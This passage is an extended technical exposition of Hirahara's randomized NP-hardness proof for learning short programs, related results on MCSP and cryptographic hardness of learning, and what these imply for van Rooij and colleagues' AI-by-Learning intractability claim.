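| 3 | 1101 | b + r = 1 | 0011 | 1 | 0 |

The input x consists of the columns for z and the masked bit, 20 bits in all. The label y is the secret bit, 1. The keys, the share bits and the masks do not appear in the sample.

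A program with party 1's key computes the masks 1 and 0 from the first two strings and removes them from the masked bits 1 and 1. This leaves 0 and 1, whose sum is the correct label. A program with the keys of parties 2 and 3 recovers 0 and 1 from the last two rows and gets the same label. A program with only party 2's key recovers r = 0, which doesn't help because r is independent of b.

Four-bit keys are too short for the actual proof because the code of any real program is far longer. With v parties and ℓ bits per share, Hirahara sets the key length λ to the larger of (2vℓ)^(2/γ) and the square of the formula's length. The example has v = 3 and ℓ = 2 after all shares are padded to the same length. With γ = 1/2, each key has 12^4 = 20,736 bits, and each input x has 124,422 bits.

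The solver has access to all of this. The circuit that represents D contains every key, because it needs the keys to produce samples. A program that stores all the keys always predicts the label, since setting all variables to true satisfies the formula. The solver has to determine whether a much shorter program could do as well, which depends on whether the formula has a low-weight satisfying assignment.

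### A cheap solution gives a short perfect program

Suppose setting some θ variables to true satisfies the formula. A program can store the keys of the θ corresponding parties, along with the formula and the parties' names. On each input, it unmasks their shares and combines them using the secret-sharing scheme. The parties form an authorized set, so the program outputs the correct label.

The program is also fast, and it computes a linear function because it only adds bits modulo 2. It is about θλ bits long. The formula and the names add little to this length, because one key is at least as long as the square of the formula's length. The reduction sets the size bound k just above θλ to leave room for them. In the example, the lowest-weight solution has weight 1, so a program with a single key is enough.

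### Too few keys leave a coin flip

The formula x1 and x2 and x3, again with θ = 1, is an example of the chance case. Its only satisfying assignment has weight 3. The shares are r, r′ and b + r + r′, where r and r′ are separate coin flips. Any two of the shares are independent of b. If each key has 1,000 bits, the shortest perfect program is about 3,000 bits long.

A program of 2,900 bits could store two keys and 900 bits of the third, but those 900 bits would give it almost no advantage over storing none of the third key. They determine the third mask only if z has a 0 in all 100 missing positions, which happens about once in 10^30 samples. Otherwise, the mask depends on unknown bits.

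The full proof has to cover every possible program, including those that store keys in compressed or scrambled form. Hirahara handles these with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Few strings have short descriptions. For example, there are fewer than 2^980 programs of under 980 bits, so the chance that one of them prints a random 1,000-bit string is less than one in a million. Hirahara shows that the keys are also hard to compress together. With probability at least 1 − 1/2^v, describing any j of them takes at least jλ − 2v bits.

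This gives a way to count the keys in a program M. Say that M contains a key if M and at most c further bits are enough to reconstruct it, where c is much smaller than λ. If M contains j keys, then M and jc further bits describe all of them. Their description cannot be shorter than jλ − 2v, so, apart from small terms:

j · (λ − c) ≤ |M| + 2v

Here |M| is the length of M in bits. If there are 20 keys of a million bits each and c is 10,000, a program of five million bits contains at most five keys.

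The next step is to show that M cannot use a share whose key it does not contain. Suppose a program could always compute the mask from z. Running it on the strings 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 would then reveal a four-bit key one bit at a time, so the program would contain the key after all. A program that predicts the mask only slightly better than chance reveals less, but a method by Goldreich and Levin still uses its predictions to produce a short list of candidate keys, and a few more bits are enough to identify the right one.

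For an advantage of 1/2^j, the number of additional bits is roughly proportional to j. This explains the unusual error term in the theorem, because an advantage above 1/2^(n^(1−γ)) would mean that M contained all but a vanishing fraction of the key.

M predicts labels rather than masks, so the proof also replaces the masked bits of every party whose key M lacks with coin flips, one party at a time. If any replacement noticeably changed M's accuracy, one could use M to predict the original mask, and M would contain the key after all. Testing party 1 this way requires producing the rest of the sample, which depends on the other parties' keys. Supplying those keys in full would add λ bits for each one and invalidate the count. Hirahara instead supplies only their masks, which have ℓ bits per party, and chooses λ much larger than vℓ.

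After the replacements, the input depends on b only through the shares whose keys M contains. To prove the theorem, Hirahara considers formulas with no satisfying assignment of weight 2θ and programs of θλ bits. Such a program contains at most slightly more than θ keys, so the parties whose shares it can unmask do not form an authorized set. Those shares are independent of b, so M is right exactly half the time. Undoing the replacements changes its accuracy by no more than the negligible term. This last step works only if the set of keys in M is the same for every sample, so Hirahara defines the set independently of the secret and the shares.

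The same counting argument works for larger gaps. If every solution has weight above gθ, programs nearly g times as long as the perfect one still fail. The argument depends only on program length in bits, not running time, so the chance case rules out slow programs as well as fast ones.

### Why the keys are random

Suppose the reduction computed the keys from the formula by a fixed method, such as taking successive digits of π. A program much shorter than a single key could then store the formula and the method, recompute all the keys, and predict every label. Every instance would belong to the perfect case, whether or not the formula had a low-weight solution, so a solver's answer would give no information about the formula. Any deterministic way of computing these keys has the same problem, because the reduction itself would be a short description of them.

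Random keys avoid this with high probability. In the example with 20 keys, the probability that some set of them has too short a description is less than one in a million. The reduction cannot check for such sets, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. But they can only spoil a chance instance, because if the formula has a low-weight solution, the perfect program works with any keys.

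*Regularization of Low Error PCPs and an Application to MCSP* (Hirahara and Moshkovitz, 2023) simplifies the proof of the companion theorem on truth tables and removes Kolmogorov complexity from it. It also identifies more exactly what the keys must provide. In this version each key is the table of a function, and the proof needs the functions to have a "direct sum" property: a circuit that computes several of them, even approximately, must be about as large as separate circuits for each of them put together. Random functions have this property with high probability, and the paper gives conditions under which explicit functions could replace them.

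### The companion result on partial truth tables

The second main theorem in Hirahara's paper concerns a problem in which the solver is given a whole truth table instead of samples. A truth table lists a function's output for every input. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem, or MCSP, is to decide from a truth table whether a circuit of at most s gates computes the function. For example, the table 0110 describes a function of two bits that is 1 when they differ, which takes three gates if NOT gates aren't counted.

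In partial MCSP, some entries of the table are open, and the circuit may output anything there. Hirahara's example is the table 0?1?, where question marks stand for the open entries. It needs no gates, because a circuit can output the first input bit unchanged.

Hirahara proved that partial MCSP is NP-hard under randomized reductions, settling a question that had been open for about fifty years. Approximation is also NP-hard, even when the task is only to distinguish tables where some small circuit matches every filled entry from tables where much larger circuits do little better than chance. The paper leaves open whether MCSP with full tables is NP-hard. Leonid Levin, one of the two discoverers of NP-completeness, delayed publishing that discovery in the early 1970s because he hoped to prove that MCSP is NP-hard.

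A partial table is a very different input from sampled data. The length of a full table is exponential in n, with about a million entries at n = 20 and about 10^30 at n = 100. An algorithm for partial MCSP may take time polynomial in that length, but an algorithm that works from samples has only time polynomial in n, so it can read only a tiny part of the table. Gaps also differ, because an open entry in a partial table has no correct answer, while a situation missing from a sample may well have one that a good program is supposed to find.

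The construction behind Perfect-vs-Chance cannot produce such a table directly. In the three-variable example, the inputs are 124,422 bits long, so the table would have 2^124,422 entries. Hirahara shortens the inputs in two ways. First, each sample uses one randomly chosen formula from the list in the collective problem, so it has to hide the shares of only a few parties. Second, a technique by Nisan and Wigderson derives all the strings that determine the masks from one short random string instead of separate coin flips. Together these changes reduce the input length to about the logarithm of the number of variables, so the reduction can write out the whole table in polynomial time.

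The remaining step is to move from programs to circuits. If no short program matches the table, no small circuit does either, because a circuit of s gates can be described in about s log s bits and simulated by a short program. The perfect case takes more work, because Hirahara has to build a small circuit that uses the same key at many places. This is possible because Uhlig proved that a circuit can evaluate one function on many inputs at once with about as many gates as a single evaluation needs.

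## The limit on program size and the research it comes from

The 2024 proof fails without its limit on program size, because a learner allowed to return longer programs can do well in both the chance case and the perfect case. A fairly small increase in the limit is enough to allow this. In learning theory, researchers have proved problems NP-hard under similar limits, but without them they can so far derive hardness only from cryptographic assumptions.

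### How much extra room breaks the proof

A learner can find such a long program by Gaussian elimination. Even in the chance case, the label is the sum modulo 2 of a fixed subset of the input bits. The learner can represent that subset as n unknown bits, and each sample then gives one linear equation in those unknowns. The program it returns is a list of n bits plus some fixed code.

For the formula (x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3) with γ = 1/2, the inputs have 124,422 bits. About 300,000 samples are almost certainly enough to make the learner's program right at least 75 percent of the time. A selection that is right less often than that fits all the samples with probability below 0.75^300,000. This probability is so small that, even with 2^124,422 possible selections, almost certainly none of the bad ones fits every sample. The shortest perfect program stores a single key of 20,736 bits, so the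 learner's program is about six times as long.

Hirahara chooses the key length λ so that n is at most λ^(1+γ/2), and k is at least λ. With γ = 1/2, a learner can therefore handle all these instances if it may return a program of up to K^1.25 bits whenever some K-bit program is good. If K is a million, K^1.25 is about 32 million.

The proof still holds if the excess is below a factor of n^η, the margin in Hirahara's chance case. At n = 2^64, that margin would be about 1,600 if the unspecified power in η were 1. With γ = 1/2, a factor of about 7,100 would always leave enough room for Gaussian elimination.

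Van Rooij and colleagues consider an engineer who buys more memory, and they treat the larger bound K′ as a new instance of the same problem. This is correct under the definition, since raising K doesn't make AI-by-Learning easy for every distribution. But the distributions that are hard for K′ have more keys or longer ones, and longer inputs, than those that are hard for K. Dr. Ingenia has only one distribution to learn, and buying memory doesn't change it. In the example, a bound just above 20,736 bits forces the learner to look for a one-key program, while a bound of 125,000 bits lets it return the result of Gaussian elimination.

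The theorem therefore supports the claim that for every memory size, there is some distribution on which a learner with that much memory fails. To show that an engineer could not succeed by adding more storage, one would need a single family of distributions on which the learner fails however much memory it has.

### Learning with and without a fixed form

In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner receives labeled examples of an unknown function from some class, drawn from an arbitrary distribution, and must with high probability produce a hypothesis that mostly agrees with the function. Goldberg and Kabanets (2025), in *Witness Encryption and NP-Hardness of Learning*, distinguish three versions. In proper learning, the hypothesis must belong to the same class as the function. In improper learning, it may be any efficient program. In semi-proper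 learning, it must come from a specific larger class, such as somewhat bigger circuits. AI-by-Learning is a form of proper learning because it uses the same bound K for the good program that has to exist and the program that the learner returns.

Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that restricting the form of a learner's output can by itself make learning computationally hard. In one of their results, the learner has to return a formula that joins three terms with "or", where each term joins variables or their negations with "and". Such a learner could be used to decide whether a graph can be colored with three colors so that neighbors differ, which is an NP-hard problem.

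The reduction uses one variable for each vertex of the graph. For every vertex, it creates an example with label 1 in which only that vertex's variable is 0. For every edge, it creates an example with label 0 in which only the variables of the two endpoints are 0. A coloring gives a formula that fits all the examples. Its red term is the AND of the variables of all vertices that are not red, and the other two terms work the same way. Conversely, a formula that fits gives a coloring, because each vertex can take the color of a term that its example satisfies. Neighbors get different colors, because a term satisfied by both their examples would also accept the example for their edge, which has label 0.

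The difficulty disappears if the learner may return a different kind of formula. Multiplying out the three terms gives clauses of up to three variables or negations each, joined with "and". With 100 variables there are at most 200³, or 8 million, such clauses. The learner can start with all of them and delete every clause that is false on some example with label 1. After enough examples, the remaining clauses predict well. The result may be much longer than the three terms, but the learner finds it in polynomial time.

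### Unlearnability from cryptography

Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989) that even improper learning, which allows a looser output format, can be hard when the labels depend on a cryptographic secret. One of their constructions uses the RSA cryptosystem, which encrypts a number x as y = x^e mod N, where N and e are public, and decrypts it as x = y^d mod N, where d is private.

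Suppose each sample is a number y, made by encrypting a number x with RSA, and its label is the last bit of x. With N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, x = 4 gives y = 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33, and the label is 0. A short, fast program that contains d can predict every label. But anyone who has N and e can produce such samples by encrypting random numbers. If a learner could use them to find a program that beat chance by a non-negligible amount, it would break RSA, because predicting the last bit that well is enough to recover x. Kearns and Valiant arranged the samples so that even a Boolean formula, a finite-state machine or a simple kind of neural network could predict every label.

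Pseudorandom functions lead to the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. Such a function has a short secret key, and no efficient algorithm that sees its values but not its key can distinguish it from a completely random function. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on average.

Suppose the situations are random strings and a pseudorandom function labels them. A program that contains the key predicts every label, so the learner has to produce a good program with probability at least δ(n). If the labels came from a random function, any program would be right only half the time on new situations. With 100-bit situations and 10^12 samples, the probability that a newly drawn situation matches one in the samples is about 10^−18. Running the learner and testing its program on new samples would therefore distinguish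 the pseudorandom function from a random one, which no efficient algorithm can do.

This argument does not use K, the bound on program size. A polynomial-time learner can only write programs of polynomial length, and it fails even when all of these are allowed. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can handle every samplable distribution, however much storage is available for the program.

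The argument requires that the learner has access only to the samples. The circuit that produces them contains the key, so a learner with the circuit could read the key from it. Hirahara's theorem doesn't need this restriction, because the distinguishing task stays hard even when the solver has the circuit. RSA also avoids the problem, because its sampling circuit needs only N and e, but it requires a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

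### Why NP-hardness stops short of improper learning

In the early 1990s, Ko asked whether finding short programs is NP-hard. The input to this problem, MINLT, is a list of labeled examples, a size limit and a time limit, and the task is to decide whether some program within both limits fits every example. Hirahara's theorem implies that MINLT is NP-hard. Both MINLT and the problem in Hirahara's theorem require short programs, so neither covers improper learning.

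In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008), Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao gave a reason why it is difficult to prove that improper learning is NP-hard. They considered reductions from SAT to improper learning in which every query to the learner is chosen before any is answered. If such a reduction exists and NP is hard on average, then one-way functions exist. Whether average-case hardness of NP implies that one-way functions exist is a central open question in cryptography, so an NP-hardness proof using such a reduction would be a breakthrough there too.

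Their argument first supposes that one-way functions don't exist. An efficient algorithm can then usually find random bits that make a given process produce a given output. To predict the label of a situation x, the algorithm finds random bits that make the sampling circuit produce x, runs the circuit on them, and reads off the label. A reduction from SAT to improper learning could use these predictions in place of a learner's program, so NP problems would be easy on average.

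This argument fails under a strict size limit. The predictor contains the whole sampling circuit and the inverting algorithm, so it is much longer than k and isn't a valid answer from a size-bounded learner. This is why Hirahara could prove NP-hardness for short programs without also settling the question about one-way functions.

The 2008 result applies only if a single reduction works for every polynomial amount of extra length and the examples it produces are not too short compared with the original formula. Goldberg and Kabanets point out that a separate reduction for each amount of extra length might avoid this barrier and would still show that NP is easy if improper learning is easy. They also strengthen the barrier by showing that, under the same conditions, one-way functions would exist if NP is not contained in BPP, without any assumption about average cases. These functions might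 be secure only at infinitely many input lengths rather than all.

Hirahara and Nanashima identify how much extra program length connects the problem to cryptography. They measure a distribution by its advice complexity, a, which is roughly the number of bits needed, besides random bits, to produce a sample. If the situations are random and a random function labels them, a is only 1, although writing down the function takes 2^n bits. In the earlier example with six masked bits, a is at most about 6, because random bits supply the rest of the sample.

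For every sufficiently large a, it is NP-hard under randomized many-one reductions to distinguish between two kinds of distribution. In the first kind, a linear-time program of s bits predicts the label almost perfectly. In the second, no program of up to a^(1−o(1)) · s bits does much better than chance, where the o(1) term goes to 0 as a grows. This problem is hard on average exactly when NP is hard on average. If the factor a^(1−o(1)) is raised to C · a for a large enough constant C, the problem is instead hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

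Their theorem cannot directly replace Hirahara's in the 2024 proof. In its chance case, the limit on programs' advantage shrinks as a grows but not as n grows, so a learner whose advantage is only 1/n² could fall below that limit.

### Newer results for circuits and fast programs

For logical circuits, the 2024 proof uses a hard problem from Goldberg and Kabanets. They give a randomized many-one reduction from SAT to distinguishing two kinds of distribution. In the first kind, some circuit of s gates predicts the label perfectly, while in the second, every circuit of up to s · n^(1/(log log n)^O(1)) gates has an advantage below a chosen bound. The bound can be one over any polynomial, provided that s is large enough in comparison.

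The bound can be chosen after the learner is fixed, so it doesn't matter that the bound is not negligible. For a learner with advantage 1/n², for example, a bound of 1/n³ leaves room for the cut-off between the two cases once n is large. For large n, the extra factor in the chance case also makes up for the difference between counting gates and counting bits. The reduction from the 2024 paper therefore works for circuits. It also works for feedforward neural networks if K counts the bits in a list of connections with fixed-precision weights, since such networks and circuits can simulate each other with little increase in size. Networks that reuse the same weights in many places, as transformers do, can have much shorter descriptions than the matching circuits, so the argument doesn't extend to them.

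The earlier difficulty was that a circuit has to look up many positions in each stored key. Goldberg and Kabanets use a method by Holmgren and Rothblum that looks up t positions in a string of m bits with roughly m + t · log³ m gates. For 100 positions in a million-bit string, that is about 1.8 million gates, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 100 million for 100 separate lookups.

Improper learning is also NP-hard in two modified settings. In the first, circuits can include a component that looks up entries in a random table, and the learner receives the whole table. For every constant c, learning circuits of size s is then NP-hard under a randomized one-query reduction, even if the learner may return circuits of size s^c, provided that s is a large enough polynomial.

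The second setting concerns programs that can jump to any position in their input. The reduction attaches a long random table to every input. In the chance case, programs fail even if they are polynomially longer and slower than the perfect program, but they never have time to read the whole table. This setting therefore replaces Hirahara's limit on program size with a limit on running time, which must be less than the input's length. An engineer could easily avoid this limit, since reading the whole input takes only linear time.

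For ordinary circuits, Goldberg and Kabanets connect improper learning with witness encryption, which locks a message with a puzzle so that anyone with a solution can read it. If the puzzle has no solution, no efficient algorithm can learn anything about the message. The reduction turns a SAT formula into a learning problem by encrypting a random bit with the formula as the puzzle. The encrypted bit is the situation, and the original bit is the label. If the formula is satisfiable, a small circuit that contains a solution predicts every label, but otherwise no circuit of polynomial size does noticeably better than chance.

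Improper learning is therefore NP-hard under a deterministic reduction if secure witness encryption exists. But witness encryption, together with the assumption that NP is not in BPP, also gives public-key encryption that is secure at infinitely many input lengths. Anyone who accepts both assumptions already has a cryptographic reason to think improper learning is hard.

*Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) extends the conditional result to distributions in which every possible situation can occur. This version is NP-hard under randomized many-one reductions if two assumptions hold in strong, subexponential forms, even when the learner may return circuits of subexponential size. The first assumption is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, a way to scramble circuits so that nobody can tell which of two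 equivalent circuits of the same size was the original. The second is that no system for proving logical formulas is close to the best possible. Together they imply that one-way functions exist, so this result also relies on cryptography. The paper describes an unconditional proof for improper learning as currently out of reach.

### The Minimum Circuit Size Problem

Research on MCSP, the problem of finding the smallest circuit for a complete truth table, has met similar obstacles. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) traces the study of MCSP to the Soviet Union in the 1950s, where researchers conjectured that it required "perebor", or exhaustive search. Someone claimed to have proved this before anyone had formally posed the P versus NP question, which such a proof would have settled.

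Cryptography gives good evidence that MCSP is hard. The truth table of a pseudorandom function has a small circuit, while almost every random table needs a very large one. A fast algorithm for MCSP could tell the two kinds of table apart, so it would rule out pseudorandom functions, as Murray and Williams note in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*.

Nobody has proved that MCSP is NP-hard, and several results limit how it could be proved. Murray and Williams showed that if MCSP is NP-complete under deterministic many-one reductions, then the complexity classes EXP and ZPP are different, which researchers believe but haven't proved. In *New Insights on the (Non)-Hardness of Circuit Minimization and Related Problems*, Allender and Hirahara considered the problem of approximating circuit size very roughly, within a factor of n^(1−o(1)). They showed that if one-way functions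 exist, this problem is neither efficiently solvable nor NP-hard.

Almost all known NP-hardness proofs for natural NP-complete problems use Levin reductions, which efficiently translate solutions between the two problems in both directions. *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2024) showed under cryptographic assumptions that no such reduction can prove that approximate versions of MCSP are NP-complete.

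Ilango nevertheless found strong evidence that MCSP is NP-complete by giving all algorithms and circuits access to the same random function. In this setting, an NP-hard covering problem reduces to MCSP. The covering problem is to find the smallest number of sets from a given list that together contain every element. The reduction gives each set a secret key and each element a random message. It encrypts each element's message separately with the key of every set that contains the element. The truth table lists all the messages and ciphertexts. A circuit can be smaller if it stores the ciphertexts and the keys of a few sets that cover everything, then decrypts the messages as needed.

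A circuit might instead store the messages and reconstruct the ciphertexts from them. Ilango's reduction prevents this by choosing ciphertexts that take a long search to find. Replacing the random function with a real cryptographic hash function gives a candidate for an ordinary reduction from SAT to MCSP, but nobody has proved that it works. Facts that hold with a random function usually hold without one, though there are exceptions.

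In 2025, according to Goldberg and colleagues, Hirahara and Ilango proved that approximating MCSP within a constant factor is NP-hard if three strong assumptions about cryptography and circuit size hold. Their reduction takes quasipolynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial, and may call the solver several times.

Another approach relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which implies that SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Ilango used it in 2020 to show that partial MCSP is hard, and *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, by Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, studied how to extend that proof to complete tables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026 with an algorithm that solves SAT with clauses of any fixed length in subexponential time. If that proof is correct,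 Ilango's result rests on a false premise. Hirahara's proof that partial MCSP is NP-hard doesn't use the hypothesis, so it would remain valid.

Whether MCSP is NP-hard was still an open question in June 2026, according to Goldberg and colleagues. Later that year, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) puts this at under 10 percent of the problems OpenAI's system attempted. None of the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is on MCSP. Even a proof that MCSP is NP-hard would leave the size limit in place, because the problem asks for a small circuit.

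### The price of a weaker assumption

The table compares the main results on learning. An entry of "none" under assumptions means the problem is NP-hard without further assumptions, but ruling out an efficient learner still requires assuming that NP is not contained in BPP.

| Result | What the learner may return | Assumption | Type of reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt and Valiant | Three-term formulas | None | Randomized, from graph coloring |
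| Kearns and Valiant | Any efficient program | RSA or a similar problem is hard | From breaking the cryptosystem |
| Pseudorandom functions | Any efficient program | One-way functions exist | From distinguishing the function from a random one |
| Hirahara | Programs up to k · n^η bits, however slow | None | Randomized, one query |
| Goldberg and Kabanets, circuits | Slightly larger circuits | None | Randomized, one query |
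| Goldberg and Kabanets, fast programs | Polynomially longer programs that can't read their whole input | None | Randomized many-one |
| Goldberg and Kabanets, encryption | Circuits of any polynomial size | Witness encryption exists | Deterministic many-one |
| Hirahara and Nanashima | Programs up to a^(1−o(1)) times longer | None | Randomized many-one |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Circuits of subexponential size | Obfuscation exists and no proof system is near-optimal | Randomized many-one |

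The NP-hardness route relies on a weaker assumption than the cryptographic one. If one-way functions exist, then NP is not contained in BPP, but nobody has proved the converse. The two routes therefore differ only if NP is hard in the worst case and one-way functions don't exist. Complexity theorists call this case Heuristica if NP problems are easy on average and Pessiland if they are hard on average.

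In either of these worlds, Hirahara's theorem still rules out an efficient learner that always finds a short program when one exists. But without one-way functions, improper learning becomes easy on average, which is why Hirahara and Nanashima have proposed renaming Pessiland "Learnabilica". So the weaker assumption extends the theorem only to worlds where an engineer who accepts longer programs could often succeed. If one-way functions exist, the cryptographic argument already proves the stronger result, which has no limit on program size.

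## What the randomized reductions do and do not establish

The proof shows that an efficient learner would put NP inside BPP, but not that it would make P equal to NP, because the argument uses randomness at two points. Hirahara's reduction draws random keys when it turns a SAT formula into an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. The testing loop, the algorithm that van Rooij and colleagues built around the learner, then draws random samples to run the learner and test its programs.

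### Kinds of reduction

A deterministic many-one reduction converts each instance of one problem into a single instance of another problem with the same answer, in polynomial time and without using randomness. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a parent who translates a hard scheduling task into a map for a child to color with three crayons. If the translation is easy, the parent can solve the scheduling task by having the child color the map.

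A randomized many-one reduction also produces a single instance, but it uses coin flips, so that instance may have a different answer from the original. Suppose the parent flips coins while translating a schedule into a map, and the child only answers whether the map can be colored. If a workable schedule always gives a colorable map, while an impossible one gives a colorable map a tenth of the time, the error is one-sided. A "no" from the child then proves that the schedule is impossible, but a "yes" could come from either kind of schedule. If workable schedules could also give uncolorable maps, the error would be two-sided.

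A Turing reduction may call the solver many times and compute with the answers. It is nonadaptive if none of its queries depends on the answer to another.

For a promise problem such as Perfect-vs-Chance, the reduction also errs if it produces an instance that violates the promise, because the solver may give any answer on that instance.

### Where each error comes from

Hirahara's reduction is a randomized many-one reduction with one-sided error. The early steps, from an NP problem to a monotone formula, are deterministic. Only the last step, which hides the shares behind keys, is randomized. As explained earlier, unlucky keys can make the reduction fail only on a chance instance. For a formula with v variables, the probability of this is at most 1/2^v.

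The testing loop is a randomized Turing reduction with two-sided error. It is nonadaptive because every call uses the same distribution and bound K, and only the samples and coin flips change. It cannot be a many-one reduction in the strict sense because the learner returns a program rather than a yes or no answer. Even if the learner never failed, the loop would still have to measure the program's accuracy.

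| | Hirahara's reduction | Testing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces | SAT to Perfect-vs-Chance | Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning |
| Calls to the solver | One | Polynomially many |
| Source of chance | Keys | Samples and the learner's coin flips |
| Error when the answer is yes | None | As small as desired |
| Error when the answer is no | At most 1/2^v | As small as desired |

### Combining the two

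The combined algorithm takes a SAT formula, draws keys, builds the sampling circuit and runs the testing loop on it. It returns "satisfiable" if the loop returns "perfect", and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. The circuit's length is polynomial in the formula's length, and the loop's running time is polynomial in the circuit's length and the size bound, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time.

Suppose the keys spoil an instance with probability 0.1, which is far higher than the real figure, and the testing loop errs with probability 0.02. On an unsatisfiable formula, the algorithm can be wrong only if the keys spoil the instance or the loop errs on an unspoiled one, so by the union bound the error probability is at most 0.12. On a satisfiable formula, the keys cause no errors, so the error probability is at most 0.02.

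The algorithm can reduce the error by running 15 times and taking the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least eight runs are wrong. If each run errs with probability 0.12, the chance of that is:

Σ C(15, i) · 0.12^i · 0.88^(15−i), summed over i = 8 to 15, ≈ 0.000126

That is about 1 in 7,900. Every run has to draw new keys. Repeating only the testing loop on one instance would nearly eliminate the loop's own error, but it would not replace bad keys, so the total error could remain near 0.1.

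Guerzhoy quotes a requirement that the learner work for every distribution, but the combined algorithm needs slightly less. Suppose the learner succeeds on 95 percent of the possible choices of keys for every satisfiable formula and fails completely on the rest. The error on satisfiable formulas then rises from 0.02 to at most 0.07, which repetition can still correct. The error on unsatisfiable formulas doesn't change, because the testing loop doesn't rely on the learner's guarantee there. The theorem therefore also rules out learners that fail on a small share of the keys, provided they succeed on the remaining keys for every formula.

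### Why the result is NP in BPP and not P = NP

Every problem in NP deterministically reduces to SAT, so an efficient learner would give a polynomial-time randomized algorithm with small error for every problem in NP, which means NP would be contained in BPP.

The algorithm could also find satisfying assignments. It sets the first variable to true and tests whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. If not, it sets the variable to false. It then moves on to the next variable. For 100 variables this takes 100 tests. Repeating each test 17 times reduces its error rate to about 1 in 20,000, so all 100 are right with probability above 99 percent. The algorithm can then check the assignment directly, so its only possible error would be to miss an assignment that exists.

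Proving P = NP would require a deterministic algorithm that is never wrong, which the combined algorithm is not. If P = BPP (deterministic algorithms can do in polynomial time whatever randomized ones can), then P would equal NP if NP were contained in BPP. But the 2024 proof doesn't establish that P = BPP, and as late as June 2026, Goldberg and colleagues listed a version of P = BPP as an extra assumption.

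The distinction matters because P and NP could differ even if NP is contained in BPP. In that case, an efficient learner would exist for the distributions that the proof uses. Hirahara notes that finding a short hypothesis that fits a set of samples is a search problem in NP. The learner could therefore draw about 7K samples and construct, bit by bit, a K-bit program that fits them, as in the search for a satisfying assignment. With that many samples, the program would very likely predict new labels well. So a proof based on these distributions can derive the theorem from P ≠ NP alone only if it also shows that P ≠ NP implies that NP is not contained in BPP.

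A weaker deterministic consequence does follow. *Modeling randomized computation*, a textbook chapter, proves that every function in BPP has circuits of polynomial size. Take SAT formulas of 100 bits, of which there are at most 2^100. Taking the majority of 243 runs, each wrong with probability at most 0.12, makes the chance of a wrong answer on any one formula less than 1/2^101. For a random choice of all the coin flips, the expected number of formulas with a wrong answer is therefore below 1/2, so some choice of flips must give the right answer on every formula.

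A circuit with those coin flips built in would decide every 100-bit formula without randomness. If an efficient learner existed, NP problems would therefore have small deterministic circuits, one for each input length. But the proof gives no efficient way to find the right coin flips, so it doesn't provide a single deterministic algorithm for all lengths.

### The meaning of "NP-hard" in the theorem

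By the textbook definition, a yes-or-no problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a deterministic many-one reduction to it. The proof instead gives a randomized Turing reduction from every problem in NP to AI-by-Learning, under the conditions on running time and programming language described in the earlier sections.

AI-by-Learning is a search problem rather than a decision problem, but this makes little difference to what NP-hardness implies. Complexity theorists often call a search problem NP-hard if an efficient deterministic algorithm could solve NP problems by repeatedly calling a solver for it. An efficient deterministic solver for such a problem would still imply P = NP.

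The sampling access is also unusual, since a standard problem instance is just a string of bits. But this causes no difficulty, because the combined algorithm has the sampling circuit and can produce the samples itself.

Because the reduction is randomized, ruling out an efficient solver for AI-by-Learning requires assuming that NP is not contained in BPP. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because BPP contains P. Assuming P ≠ NP is enough for a problem that is NP-hard in the textbook sense.

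Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a proof of "inherent intractability (formally, NP-hardness)". That is accurate if NP-hardness means hardness under randomized Turing reductions, but the proof does not establish NP-hardness in the textbook sense. Specialists do use the term for randomized reductions, but they usually name the kind. Hirahara mentions only NP-hardness in the paper's title but adds "under randomized polynomial-time many-one reductions" in the abstract. Hirahara and Nanashima also specify randomized reductions, both for the 2022 result and for their own.

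The distinction affects the final step of the 2024 proof sketch, which derives a "polynomial-time bounded-error probabilistic algorithm" for Perfect-vs-Chance and concludes that this contradicts the problem's intractability. If "intractable" means NP-hard, there is no contradiction, even if P ≠ NP, because an NP-hard problem might have an efficient randomized algorithm. The contradiction requires the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. A precise version of the theorem would be that AI-by-Learning has no polynomial-time learner unless NP is contained in BPP.

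### Making the hardness reduction deterministic

The earlier objection to computed keys also applies to deterministic reductions that use no keys. Suppose a deterministic reduction turned a SAT formula of L bits into a distribution in which every situation has a single label. A program could store the formula and rerun the reduction to get the sampling circuit. It could then search for random bits that make the circuit produce the situation x, and return the label that comes with it.

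This program would be extremely slow but always right, and only slightly longer than L bits. Since the chance case excludes slow programs too, an unsatisfiable formula could become a chance instance only if the size bound k were at most about L. Hirahara's bound is too large for this, because the length of a single key is already at least the square of the monotone formula's length.

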